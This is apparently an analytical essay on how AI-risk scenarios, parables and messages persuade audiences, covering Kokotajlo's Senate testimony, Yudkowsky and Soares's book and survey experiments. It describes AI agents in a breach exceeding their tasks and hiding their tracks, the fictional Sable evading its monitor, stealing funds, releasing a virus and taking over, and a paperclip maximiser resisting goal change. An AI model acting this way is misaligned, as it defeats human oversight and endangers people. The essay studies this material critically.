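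Suppose an official in 2026 is considering a ban on publishing the most powerful models. The ban would prevent many of the attacks in the second ending, but in the first it would take away useful tools and leave people more dependent on a few large companies. Spending on computer security would help in both. An official who had read only one ending would probably be too sure about the ban.

This format also presents rivalry with China as something that could change. In "Plateau", talk of an arms race fades because officials in both countries decide that AI will not give either a decisive military advantage. *AI 2027* includes the race in both endings, so a reader could easily conclude that it is inevitable.

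Having many branches also has drawbacks. Ten endings are harder to remember or turn into a film than two. A reader who thinks AI is overhyped can choose "Plateau" and ignore the rest, although the slowdown in that ending, set in late 2026, has not happened. *AI 2027* gives such a reader no comfortable ending, which may be one reason it got a bigger reaction.

### Kokotajlo before the Senate

Kokotajlo testified to the Senate's disaster management subcommittee on September 30, 2026, and published the five-minute talk two days later as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026). He described a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and did not mention *AI 2027*, *AI 2040* or China. He guessed that there was about a 50 percent chance that AI would be doing the whole research process by the end of 2028.

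He cited the Hugging Face breach as evidence. About a thousand AI agents took part, he said, and they knew they were going beyond their assigned tasks. They had been given some training to keep them in line with human intentions, and their scores on tests of that training had looked reasonable. If companies automated research, the groups of agents would be hundreds of times larger, and people might not notice the same behaviour until it was too late. He argued that AI systems can increasingly tell when they are being tested, that their reasoning is getting harder to follow, and that they may soon be good enough at hacking to cover their tracks.

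A senator could doubt every date in *AI 2027* and still accept that the breach had happened. The claim that such a breach could lead to a catastrophe was still a forecast, but it required readers to assume much less than Kokotajlo had asked them to in 2025.

He asked for far more transparency. OpenAI had let METR investigate only one of several incidents and had given it six days on its premises. He compared this to investigating a death at Jurassic Park without being allowed to ask about the other escaped dinosaurs. He also asked for a shift of computing power away from automating AI research. By recent estimates, Anthropic and OpenAI each used around half of their computing power for research and development, and he suggested about 10 percent.

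That would be a fivefold cut. Under the square-root rule he had given Lawfare, a year of research would then take about 2.2 years. The estimate depends on his rule, which was a guess, and on companies not relabeling research as something else. Outsiders could check for relabeling only if Congress also granted his first request.

Neither measure depended on an agreement with China. Kokotajlo also addressed Vance's suspicion, voiced two weeks earlier, that companies wanted regulation for their own benefit. He said that if companies were really slowing down, the measured trend of progress towards automated research would bend downwards, and everyone could see it.

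The administration had already chosen another course, unveiling an executive order on "super intelligence" and an agreement with the industry the day before the hearing. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

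## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: stories inside an argument

*AI 2027* is a story with its reasoning in the notes and supplements, while Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is an argument with stories inside it. The book became a bestseller and divided reviewers, some of whom accepted much of the argument but disliked the stories. Its short parables follow an earlier one, from 2003, about a machine that makes paperclips. That parable became famous, but many people took from it a lesson that Yudkowsky considers false.

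### The paperclip maximiser

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He thought that picturing a superintelligence as humanlike caused many mistakes, and he first used the example in a list of ways it might differ from people. It might serve people with no wish to rebel, or it might pursue a completely arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips. Later in the paper, well-meaning programmers make a mistake in designing the machine's goals, and it turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories.

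Bostrom doubts that a very intelligent machine would drop its goal because the goal is silly, since an agent judges every option by its present goal. Suppose the engineers want to change the machine's goal from making paperclips to making staples. The change would leave the world with fewer paperclips, so the machine would judge it bad and resist, even without any hatred of people.

According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Paperclip Maximizer*, Yudkowsky meant the parable to be about developers who ask for something sensible and get a machine that pursues a goal that looks arbitrary to them. Many people instead took it to be about a machine that was told to make paperclips and obeyed too well. On that reading the danger is easy to avoid, since nobody would give a powerful AI such a stupid instruction. Researchers call a badly chosen goal an outer alignment failure, and a failure to instil the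 chosen goal an inner alignment failure. More careful instructions would help only with outer alignment failures.

The confusion was not entirely readers' fault. Yudkowsky mentioned paperclips on a mailing list in March 2003, months before Bostrom presented his paper, but only in passing. Bostrom's fuller version does include a mistake by the programmers, so readers who learned from it that badly designed goals are dangerous had understood one of his two points. The choice of paperclips probably added to the confusion, because it makes people imagine a factory owner who wanted paperclips made.

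### The sparrows and the owl

Bostrom opened his 2014 book *Superintelligence* with a fable. Some sparrows, tired of building nests, imagine how easy life would be if they had an owl to help with the work and watch out for the cat. They set off to look for an owl egg. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle asks whether they should first learn how to tame an owl. An elder bird replies that taming sounds very difficult, so they should find the egg first. Two or three sparrows stay behind to work on taming, and find it very hard without an owl to practise on. Bostrom does not say how the story ends.

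The fable's lesson is that people should know how to control a superintelligence before they build one. The main difficulty, which also appears in the fable, is that they have nothing to practise on.

The sparrow fable is easy to misread because owls eat sparrows. A reader could conclude that AI would be hostile by nature, which is the idea the paperclip example was supposed to dispel. A reader could also mistake the fable for an argument against ever having an owl, though Scronkfinkle only wants the taming done first. In 2003, Bostrom himself thought that building superintelligence as soon as possible, but with great care, would minimize the overall risk.

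### The robots people already knew

Far more people had seen a film about AI than had encountered either parable. In *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic*, Kelley, Yang and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries in July 2019 and asked where they had learned about AI. Forty percent named films or television shows, compared with 45 percent for social media, 42 percent for television reports and 13 percent for their own use of AI products. The paper also cites a 2016 CBS News survey in which 19 percent of respondents had seen none of several films such as *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*.

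In *The Terminator*, a military computer called Skynet builds armed robots to exterminate humanity, and human soldiers fight back. The paperclip maximiser has no malice toward people and doesn't need an army. If it were as capable as Bostrom supposed, there would probably be no war, because people would lose before they knew they were in a conflict. Someone who expects Skynet will look for malice and armed robots, and may feel reassured when they find neither.

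The survey does not show how many people expected Skynet, because respondents could name several sources and could have learned about AI from a film without believing it. The answers also predate ChatGPT, which had 700 million weekly users by September 2025, according to Collier's *More Was Possible*. Many people now picture AI as a polite chatbot and have trouble seeing how it could hurt anyone.

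### How the book divides the work

Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, at first to build a superintelligence, and then changed his mind about whether this was safe. Soares is its president. Yudkowsky had already had great success with a long novel set in the world of Harry Potter that teaches scientific reasoning. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, says in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that hundreds of thousands of people read it. He adds that he still meets MIT students working on AI safety who admit in private that the novel drew them in. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that a story can recruit specialists even if it never reaches the general public.

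In their 2025 book for general readers, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods at all like today's, everyone on Earth will die. The first part of the book gives their reasons. Companies train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so they cannot directly choose what a system will want. The main comparison is with evolution, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who use contraception and drink calorie-free sodas. Training could likewise produce an AI whose goals have little to do with what its developers rewarded. A superintelligence with such goals would use resources that people need to live, and people would be unable to stop it.

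Short parables each illustrate one step of this argument. In one, gods compete using the species they designed, and the god of early humans says he is about to win. The others point out that his apes have no claws or poison. The redwood-god cannot see how an animal would reach the moon when its body produces no rocket fuel. The parable supports the claim that intelligence is a form of power, even when nobody can say in advance how it will be used.

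Another story concerns Mink, a chatbot that a company trains to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent and cages people so that they will chat with it forever. Other versions are more complicated. In one, Mink prefers artificial chat partners, as some men prefer cartoon characters to real women, and kills everyone. In another, strings of nonsense trigger its sense of engagement more strongly than conversation does, much as opioids trigger human pleasure, and it spends eternity on those. Mink is a better parable than the paperclip maximiser in one respect, because nobody in it asks for anything absurd, so a reader can hardly conclude that the company only needed a more sensible goal.

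The second part of the book is one long story. A company called Galvanic tests its new AI, Sable, by running it on all the company's chips at once to solve hard mathematical problems. Galvanic is fairly careful and has a smaller AI watch Sable's reasoning. Sable develops a way of thinking that the monitor can't follow, and arranges for its new aims to pass into the version that Galvanic sells to the public. Copies of that version find each other, steal cryptocurrency and rent computers. Sable then releases a virus that feels like a mild cold but, a month later, gives people an average of twelve cancers. Governments and companies, desperate for cures, give Sable enormous computing power. It becomes superintelligent, and people die either because Sable kills them or as a side effect of its industry, for instance when waste heat boils the oceans.

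The third part proposes a treaty to stop AI development. An international body would monitor any cluster of more than eight of the best 2024 chips, and as a last resort, signatories would bomb data centres that broke the rules.

### Why the writers call the story an illustration

Yudkowsky and Soares say on the book's website, in *Resources for Part II*, that the Sable story "isn't a prediction". They accept that its details make it unlikely, as those of *AI 2027* did. They explain in *Why did you pick this setup?* that they chose the setup because it was plausible and easy to write. They set the story in the near future mainly to avoid inventing decades of technology. They expect the real future to be much stranger. A realistic story would be full of unexplained details that readers would find hard to believe, so Yudkowsky and Soares call theirs "more plausible, and thus less realistic".

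They told a story anyway because some people feel the danger only after picturing a specific way it could happen. They say ten or a hundred stories would be more convincing, because readers could see many different paths lead to the same end. The website sketches a few other openings. In one, progress stalls for years until someone finds a better algorithm. In another, there is never a breakthrough, and people patch each problem as it appears until one day the AI systems are strong enough to take over.

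This is a reasonable use of a story, but it means the story cannot count as evidence. The disputed claim is that nearly all paths end in extinction, and one example cannot establish that. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges that its case depends on the arguments in the first part.

### Sales and endorsements

The book came out on September 16, 2025. MIRI (2025) reported in a fundraising appeal that it reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and *The New Yorker* put it among the best books of the year so far. Zvi noted in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it reached number two for nonfiction on Apple Books in Britain. MIRI spent far more producing and promoting the book than it earned, but considered the loss acceptable because the purpose was to raise an alarm. These rankings are some evidence against the view that talk of extinction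 drives people away, though book buyers are an unusual group.

People who agree on little else endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, including the economist Ben Bernanke, the geneticist George Church, a retired three-star general, the actress Whoopi Goldberg and the political strategist Steve Bannon. In a quote on Penguin's page for the book, the actor Stephen Fry singled out the writers' gift for "analogy, metaphor and parable".

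MIRI says that interviews with the two writers drew millions of views, that strangers now seem more aware of the issue, and that several members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking. But MIRI had a reason to emphasize good news, since it was promoting the book and asking for donations at the time, and the members of Congress may have been speaking out of politeness. MIRI also said it was too early to judge the book's impact with confidence.

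### The critics and the replies

Reviews ranged from very warm to contemptuous. *The Guardian*'s reviewer thought anyone who cares about the future should read the book, while the *New York Times* reviewer compared it to a Scientology manual. The more useful criticism came from people who already worried about AI.

Alexander recommended the book to general readers but thought the Sable story failed. His main objection was to the new technique that makes Sable suddenly much smarter when it runs on more chips. He thought that nothing quite like it existed, and that it conveniently turned a story of gradual change, with many competing AIs and some time to catch them, into one where a single AI becomes dangerous overnight. Each later twist, he thought, gives readers another chance to decide that the story sounds crazy. He preferred the duller plot of *AI 2027*, in which companies hand over control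 because it makes economic sense. He had a stake in that comparison, but 80,000 Hours' video team seems to have seen a similar problem. When it retold the Sable story in a 40-minute film, it changed several of Sable's abilities to resemble those of current systems, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

The writers briefly answer such complaints on their website. They say that a story with only one AI as smart as Sable is partly just realistic, and that they chose an "especially slow and comprehensible" version of how Sable gains power.

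Collier thought the suddenness was a fault in the argument as well as the story. If AI improves gradually, people can learn from weaker systems and correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that humanity gets only one try, which seems to assume a sudden jump. Yet Collier found only two sentences about such a jump, in the introduction. Yudkowsky replied that his case does not depend on one. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied at greater length in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. In a comment on that piece, Collier conceded that she had overstated Yudkowsky and Soares's view of self-improvement, but maintained that their scenario needs a sharp break between the first dangerous AI and everything before it.

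The opening in which people patch problems until the takeover happens on an ordinary Tuesday gives Yudkowsky some support, since only the takeover is sudden. But it doesn't answer Collier's question of why years of patching would teach people too little to prevent the takeover.

Other critics thought the stories had taken the place of evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, by Mechanize, complained that nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is one. Mechanize has an interest in the question because it wants to automate work. The analogy with evolution shows that a process can produce minds that want things other than what it selected for, but not how likely this is for AI, because engineers can test and retrain a system, while evolution had no intentions. Even Harms, who defends the book, agrees with the philosopher William MacAskill that the comparison is informative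 but of limited value (Harms, in *Max Harms's Shortform*).

MacAskill also objected to a common defence of the book. In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger argued that nobody could be more than 90 percent sure that all the optimistic assumptions hold, so the chance of ruin must be at least 10 percent. MacAskill answered that the book does not argue for a 10 percent chance. That is fair. A 10 percent chance of extinction would still justify drastic action, but the book's title makes a much stronger claim.

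The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* similarly complained that the book had little argument for a premise it needed, that nobody could build a superintelligence that simply answers questions and has no long-term goals. The reviewer accepted that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, and likened people's plans for containing one to a cookie raid by five-year-olds. But the reviewer was unsure whether people could shape an AI's goals safely, and reading the book didn't change that. Transformer's *Book Review* found the parables often effective but the prose smug, and feared that the style would undermine the warning.

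One critic later shifted slightly because of an experiment. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* had argued that the book never shows that a capable AI must come to want things. A new preface to the republished review described tests in which Anthropic asked its models to grade transcripts. The models gave a favourable grade about 74 percent of the time when a bad grade would get the author "punished", and 3 percent of the time when a good grade would do so. The reviewer thought this might be the beginning of AI wanting things, although the models may only have been imitating human kindness.

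### The Harvard survey

The best measurement of how the book's arguments affect an audience comes from a public event at Harvard on March 11, 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Kestin and Soares (2026) reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them completed an anonymous survey both before and after.

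The main question was how likely AI would be to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven probability ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent. They also rated their confidence in that answer, said whether they agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and gave their occupation. Afterwards they answered the same questions again and said how much they had heard about the subject before that day.

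Kestin and Soares report that the median answer rose from 50 to 70 percent, based on its move from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range. This makes the change look larger than it was. Sixty-one percent of people gave the same answer both times, and the average rose by about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. The median can only move a whole range at a time, so a few people crossing a boundary were enough to raise it by twenty points.

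| Heard about the subject before | People | Raised their estimate | Kept it | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 61% | 7% | +6 points |

The bottom row also includes one person who had heard nothing before. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest rise among those who had heard only a little. Agreement that the risk should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 percent, and strong agreement from 73 to 85 percent.

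The main result is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 35 people who changed their estimate, 29 raised it. If each had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least that lopsided toward higher estimates would occur about once in 17,000 tries. Newcomers changed their estimates most, which fits the idea that many people had not considered the subject before. The drop among experts means very little because it rests on two people.

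Bias is a more serious problem. The audience had chosen to attend an evening event about a book with this title, and their median estimate was already 50 percent beforehand. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5 percent, though without the assumption that companies would face little interference. The newcomers at Harvard started from about the same estimates as everyone else there, so they weren't typical members of the public either. Half of the audience did not complete both surveys, and those who did may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge these weaknesses.

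The study has three other limitations that they don't list. It had no control group, such as a similar audience that answered the same questions before and after an unrelated talk, so the survey can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of answering twice in a room full of worried people. Soares had an interest in the result, because he co-wrote the book, gave the talk and co-wrote the study. Nobody surveyed the audience again later, so it is unknown whether these estimates lasted. In one small study, the distress that people felt after *The Day After* had largely gone within three days.

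Kestin and Soares also did not compare the parables with plain argument. Soares used his 13 minutes to summarise the case for danger. The shift among newcomers is therefore weak evidence that an hour of explanation and debate can change minds, and no evidence that the stories of Mink or Sable would have changed them.

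## Experiments on vivid stories and on extinction messages

Randomised experiments can show whether stories work better than arguments, which the Harvard survey could not. Researchers randomly assign people to read a story or something else, so a large difference between the groups afterwards probably comes from the text. Psychologists have run such experiments on many subjects and found that stories change opinions moderately. A few teams have run them on AI risk, mostly with very short texts, and found smaller or less consistent effects.

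### How a story persuades

In *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, Green and Brock (2000) proposed that stories persuade through "transportation", a state in which the story absorbs a reader's attention, imagination and feelings. They argued that someone in this state is less aware of facts that contradict the story and less inclined to argue with it. The events may also feel more like personal experience.

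In their first experiment, 97 students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page true story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. The story implies, without arguing, that such stabbings are common and that psychiatric patients should be more tightly restricted. The students then answered questions about violence and psychiatric patients, and rated how absorbed they had been. The more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common than the less absorbed half did, with an average combined score of 11.35 against 10.26 on two questions with eight possible answers each. They also tended to favour tighter restrictions on psychiatric patients, though chance could more easily explain that difference.

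Green and Brock had only measured absorption, not manipulated it, so it was possible that people who already feared violence found the story more absorbing. They checked this with 50 students whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks earlier, and those beliefs did not predict absorption. In a later experiment with 258 people, they used reading instructions that reduced absorption, and the readers given them held beliefs less in line with the story.

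Some of the 97 students read the murder story laid out as a newspaper report, and others read it as a short story from a fiction magazine. The label made almost no difference to how absorbed they were or what they believed. If the same is true of stories about AI, readers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may come to believe what the Sable story implies even though Yudkowsky and Soares call it an illustration. That would help campaigners, but a disclaimer would also do little to protect readers from a misleading story.

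Absorbed readers also noticed fewer false notes in the text. A twist that readers find absurd may therefore break their absorption and start them looking for other faults. Alexander's complaint about the twists in the Sable story fits this idea, but nobody has tested it on that story.

### How large the effects are and how long they last

*Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives* (Braddock and Dillard, 2016) pooled the results of many studies. Across 7,376 people, the correlation between exposure to a story and beliefs that agreed with it was .17, which means that exposure accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in people's beliefs. The correlation for attitudes was .19.

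*The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) pooled 77 experiments on films, television and radio dramas, with more than 24,000 participants in 12 countries. Compared with no message or an unrelated one, stories moved attitudes by 0.28 standard deviations, beliefs by 0.32, intentions by 0.30 and behaviour by 0.21. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. An effect of 0.28 means the average person who saw or heard the story agreed with its message more strongly than about 61 percent of those who did not.

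The effects were about as large after a delay as they were immediately, and in some studies they lasted months or even years. By contrast, research on *The Day After* found that people's increased thinking about nuclear war faded within weeks. The kind of story may partly explain the difference, since the pooled experiments included radio and television series, which can repeat a message over many episodes. Researchers may also be more likely to follow up on a programme they expect to have a lasting effect.

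Rahmani and colleagues found smaller effects in everyday settings than in laboratories and online surveys. Most of the AI experiments took place online, so the same texts may have smaller effects outside a survey.

The meta-analysis also covered how much priority people gave to an issue, which is close to salience. The estimated effect was positive, but too uncertain to distinguish from zero because few experiments had measured it. AI's low ranking among public problems in 2025 reflected the priority people gave it, so the research on stories provides the least evidence about the outcome that campaigners most need to change.

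It is also uncertain whether a story persuades better than a plain message with the same content. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 studies that compared their effects immediately and later. Stories had a greater effect on attitudes and intentions at both times, but not on beliefs. Rahmani and colleagues, who also had only 14 such comparisons, found no significant difference on any outcome. *The persuasive effects of narratives* (Ma and Nan, 2025), a review of 30 earlier reviews, found an overall advantage for stories but mixed evidence when they were compared with statistics.

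These results are compatible if the advantage is real but small. In that case, the main benefit of a story may be that more people choose to read or watch it, as Rahmani and colleagues suggest. An experiment that gives every participant a text cannot detect this benefit. This may have been the largest benefit for *AI 2027*, whose video version was widely watched.

### Identified victims and statistics

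People tend to respond more strongly to one person in trouble than to a large number of victims. Tabi Ward tested whether this holds for AI risks in a study for her honours thesis. As Ward and colleagues report in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia each read one short story about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had one version that followed an individual victim and another that described the scale of the problem with statistics. The researchers measured readers' concern before and after the story.

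Concern rose after every story. It was slightly lower, by 0.06 points, among people who read the statistical version than among those who read about an individual (b = −.06, p = .016). If the two versions worked equally well, a gap at least this large would appear about 1.6 percent of the time.

The effect is probably real but very small. The average rose by as much as it would have if six in every hundred readers had answered one point higher. The p-value and sample size imply a gap of at most about 0.11 standard deviations. If you picked one reader of each version at random, the one who read about a victim would be the more concerned of the two roughly 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if both versions had the same effect.

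The study had no group that read nothing about AI, so the rise in concern after every story could have come partly from answering the same questions twice, as at Harvard. Only the comparison between the two versions is a proper experiment. It compares two ways of presenting a harm, so it does not show how much reading a story raises concern compared with reading nothing.

Ward and colleagues attribute the difference to vividness, meaning how concrete, easily pictured and emotionally engaging a story is. They used a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect occurs through an intermediate factor. Of the 0.06 points, 0.04 occurred through readers' ratings of vividness. The remaining 0.02 was not statistically significant, so they concluded that vividness fully explained the effect.

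That conclusion is too strong. A third of the effect remained, and the study was simply too small to tell whether that part was real. A more basic problem is that the researchers randomly assigned the victim and not the vividness. People who worry easily may also find stories more vivid, which would link the two ratings even if vividness did not cause concern. Being worried could also make a story seem more vivid in hindsight. To settle the matter, researchers could write a plain and a vivid version of both the victim story and the statistical one, and assign people to all four at random. (A figure caption in the post says the victim stories were *less* vivid. This contradicts the text and is probably a mistake.)

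The most compelling story was about the victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only one set in a hypothetical future; the others came from news reports. An invented future harm can therefore be as compelling as real ones, which is encouraging for people who write about superintelligence. This holds at least when the harm happens to one person and readers already understand it, as they do poisoning, which is easier to picture than loss of control.

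A commenter on the post also objected that raising concern is a poor goal unless people come to understand something true about the danger. None of the study's measures would show whether they had.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Participants saw five headlines with opening lines about either AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style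 of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not tone.

The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently make people less concerned about present harms. People thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, whatever headlines they had seen.

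The second experiment gives the critics some support. People who saw the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of hypotheses, the p-value was .051, just above the usual threshold for significance. The larger third experiment found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. Its p-value implies that a fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with that result. Any distraction effect on these ratings is probably small.

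But the survey ratings cannot test all of the critics' argument. Even if people rate both dangers highly, as Denise would, newspapers and congressional committees have limited space and time, and critics fear that extinction will take up too much of both.

The headlines were also not full narratives, and people answered the questions right after reading them. Hoes and Gilardi recorded whether people signed a petition for responsible AI, but they do not report the result in the main text.

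A smaller experiment suggests that a text can make AI seem threatening without mentioning extinction. In *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media (AOSM) Concept Increases Perception*, 170 Americans read a short article about either social media on which AI agents talk only to each other or AI that helps people. Those who read about the agents saw AI as more of an existential threat, and most of the effect came from heavy users of AI. The sample was small, and the article about helpful AI may have reassured its readers, which would make the article about agents look more alarming than it was.

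### Extinction against jobs and children

Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction warnings can change what people believe about AI, but Trippenbach and colleagues argue that such warnings fail to mobilise the public. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 one-sentence messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. The test included three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

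The study used maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Each person answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times on average. This method prevents people from calling everything important, which is a common problem with rating scales.

Jobs scored highest, followed by children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Existential risk had the lowest average, below inequality and mental health. It was worst or second-worst for most groups but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract describes it as the worst theme "across all demographics".

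The ranking shows which messages people prefer, but the messages at the bottom may still have an effect, because some message must come last even if all of them work. Suppose 20 people in every thousand would sign a petition without any message, 60 after a warning about extinction and 80 after one about jobs. A MaxDiff test could put the extinction warning last even though it tripled the number of signatures. The ranking could look the same if no message persuaded anyone to sign. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need a group that saw no message and a count of actual signatures.

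People are also poor judges of what will make them act. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, far more people promised to sign a petition than signed it. Trippenbach and colleagues found a hint of the same problem in their focus groups, where people worried a great deal about jobs but rarely connected this with politics. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

An average over the whole public may also be the wrong measure for a campaign, because a small number of very active people can achieve a lot. A message that doesn't interest most people but persuades one in a hundred to volunteer every week could be more useful than one that everybody mildly likes. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that early warnings of extinction moved the people who now work on AI safety, but regard those people as unusual.

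With three messages per theme, one badly written sentence can also lower a theme's average. This happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore" did very badly. Without that message, people chose the theme as best and worst about equally often. The researchers tried to keep the messages similar in length and gave the themes comparable treatments, but three sentences are a small sample of the ways to describe extinction.

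Two of the four researchers work for the campaigning nonprofit Seismic, one for the Centre for Future Generations, and one for the agency Blue State. They believe that the danger of extinction is real, so they had no obvious reason to want warnings about it to fail. But Seismic's five-country survey had already identified jobs and relationships as promising themes, and the test supported the strategy based on that survey. People who favour a theme may also unintentionally write better messages for it.

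Despite these weaknesses, the test is reasonable evidence that a short message about jobs or children appeals to more Americans than a short one about extinction. The researchers conclude that plain statements of a tangible risk worked better than "emotionally vivid but detached storytelling", but the storytelling they tested was a single sentence, which gives readers almost no time to become absorbed. The test is therefore much weaker evidence about *AI 2027* or the parables.

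### Whether support won through jobs would carry over

Campaigners who care about loss of control could follow the advice and talk about jobs instead, but voters who worry about jobs would probably ask for policies on jobs. Retraining schemes, wage insurance and a tax on automation might help workers, but they would do little to keep people in control of a superintelligence.

Trippenbach and colleagues point out that worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into a single political cause, the environment. They think public anger about suicides after conversations with chatbots could similarly lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Governments could then use the same rules and agencies against catastrophic risks.

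They write that this could happen, depending on what campaigners and officials do. Governments might stop at age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans, which could calm the public without giving regulators new powers. Companies might also portray the whole campaign as a moral panic.

How far the benefit spreads probably depends on the rule. Whistleblower protection would help both an employee who finds a chatbot harming teenagers and one who finds an AI system sabotaging safety research. Tests before public release carry over less well, because a company can use a system to automate its own research for months without releasing it. In *AI 2027*, the most dangerous systems do much of their work inside the company. Kokotajlo's proposal to shift computing power away from automating AI research does not fit naturally into a campaign about jobs or children.

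Warning directly about extinction also has a drawback, because politicians have little reason to act on a risk that the public cares about but ranks below everything else. A campaign could warn about both jobs and extinction and ask for rules that address both. No experiment has yet tested whether people who join a campaign over jobs go on to support measures against loss of control.

### Ten short arguments

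If extinction messages are weak, the particular argument they use may be the reason. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) condenses the case into ten arguments, each a short list of premises. One is that people will build AI systems that pursue goals of their own and will fail to give them the right goals. Another is that experts are worried.

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* tested arguments about AI risk on about 570 Americans, 500 of them in the main poll. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or leave humanity largely powerless. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave a new estimate.

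In the main poll, 20 percent of people raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it and 65 percent kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percent (apparently percentage points). If the arguments had no effect, a split at least this uneven between rises and falls would still happen about 7 percent of the time.

Grace and Young also wrote a fake argument as a control. They introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but wrote only that AI might contribute substantially to music. It was reassuringly the third-worst text at raising estimates, but people rated it the third most compelling. Ratings of how compelling a text is therefore seem to measure something other than its power to change minds. MaxDiff tests may have the same problem, since they rely on the same kind of judgement.

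Appeals to expert opinion raised people's estimates least. One plausible explanation, suggested by a reader of the post, is that the experts sounded reassuring to many people. The text gave 5 percent as an example of the probability that experts assign to extinction, but people's own estimates already had a median of 11 percent and an average of 24 percent. The arguments that did best described familiar human processes getting out of control, such as change that is too fast or tools that are too destructive. Arguments about AI as a rival did less well.

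The most important result may come from the small first round, in which counterarguments were listed below each argument. In that round, 21 people lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 did not change them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates moved upwards overall. Outside an experiment, people who hear a warning about AI will often hear a rebuttal too, so tests without one may exaggerate the lasting effect. Estimates still rose at Harvard, where Soares faced counterarguments but could answer them. People who read a story or leaflet have no speaker there to answer objections.

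This was a casual poll, as its creators admit. With 11 texts and 500 people, only about 45 people read each text, so the arguments could easily rank differently in another sample. The answer format also affected the results. People changed their estimates more often when they used a slider, perhaps because it is hard to hit the same number twice, and gave lower estimates when they chose from buttons that included "under 1 percent".

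The poll also shows how much the results depend on the question. After a three-minute article about superintelligence, 52 percent of the readers in Wilson's pilot said they had become moderately or much more concerned. Grace and Young asked for a number before and after, and only 20 percent gave a higher one the second time. The texts differed, but people are probably also more willing to say that a text affected them than to change their answer.

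### Stories about the reader's own life

Trippenbach and colleagues thought that superintelligence failed to engage people because nobody could relate it to personal experience. An experiment in *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) suggests a way to address that problem, though it was not about AI risk. The researchers built a system that helps people write a story about their own lives in a possible future. People answer questions about their circumstances, then the system drafts an opening and suggests a few words whenever they pause.

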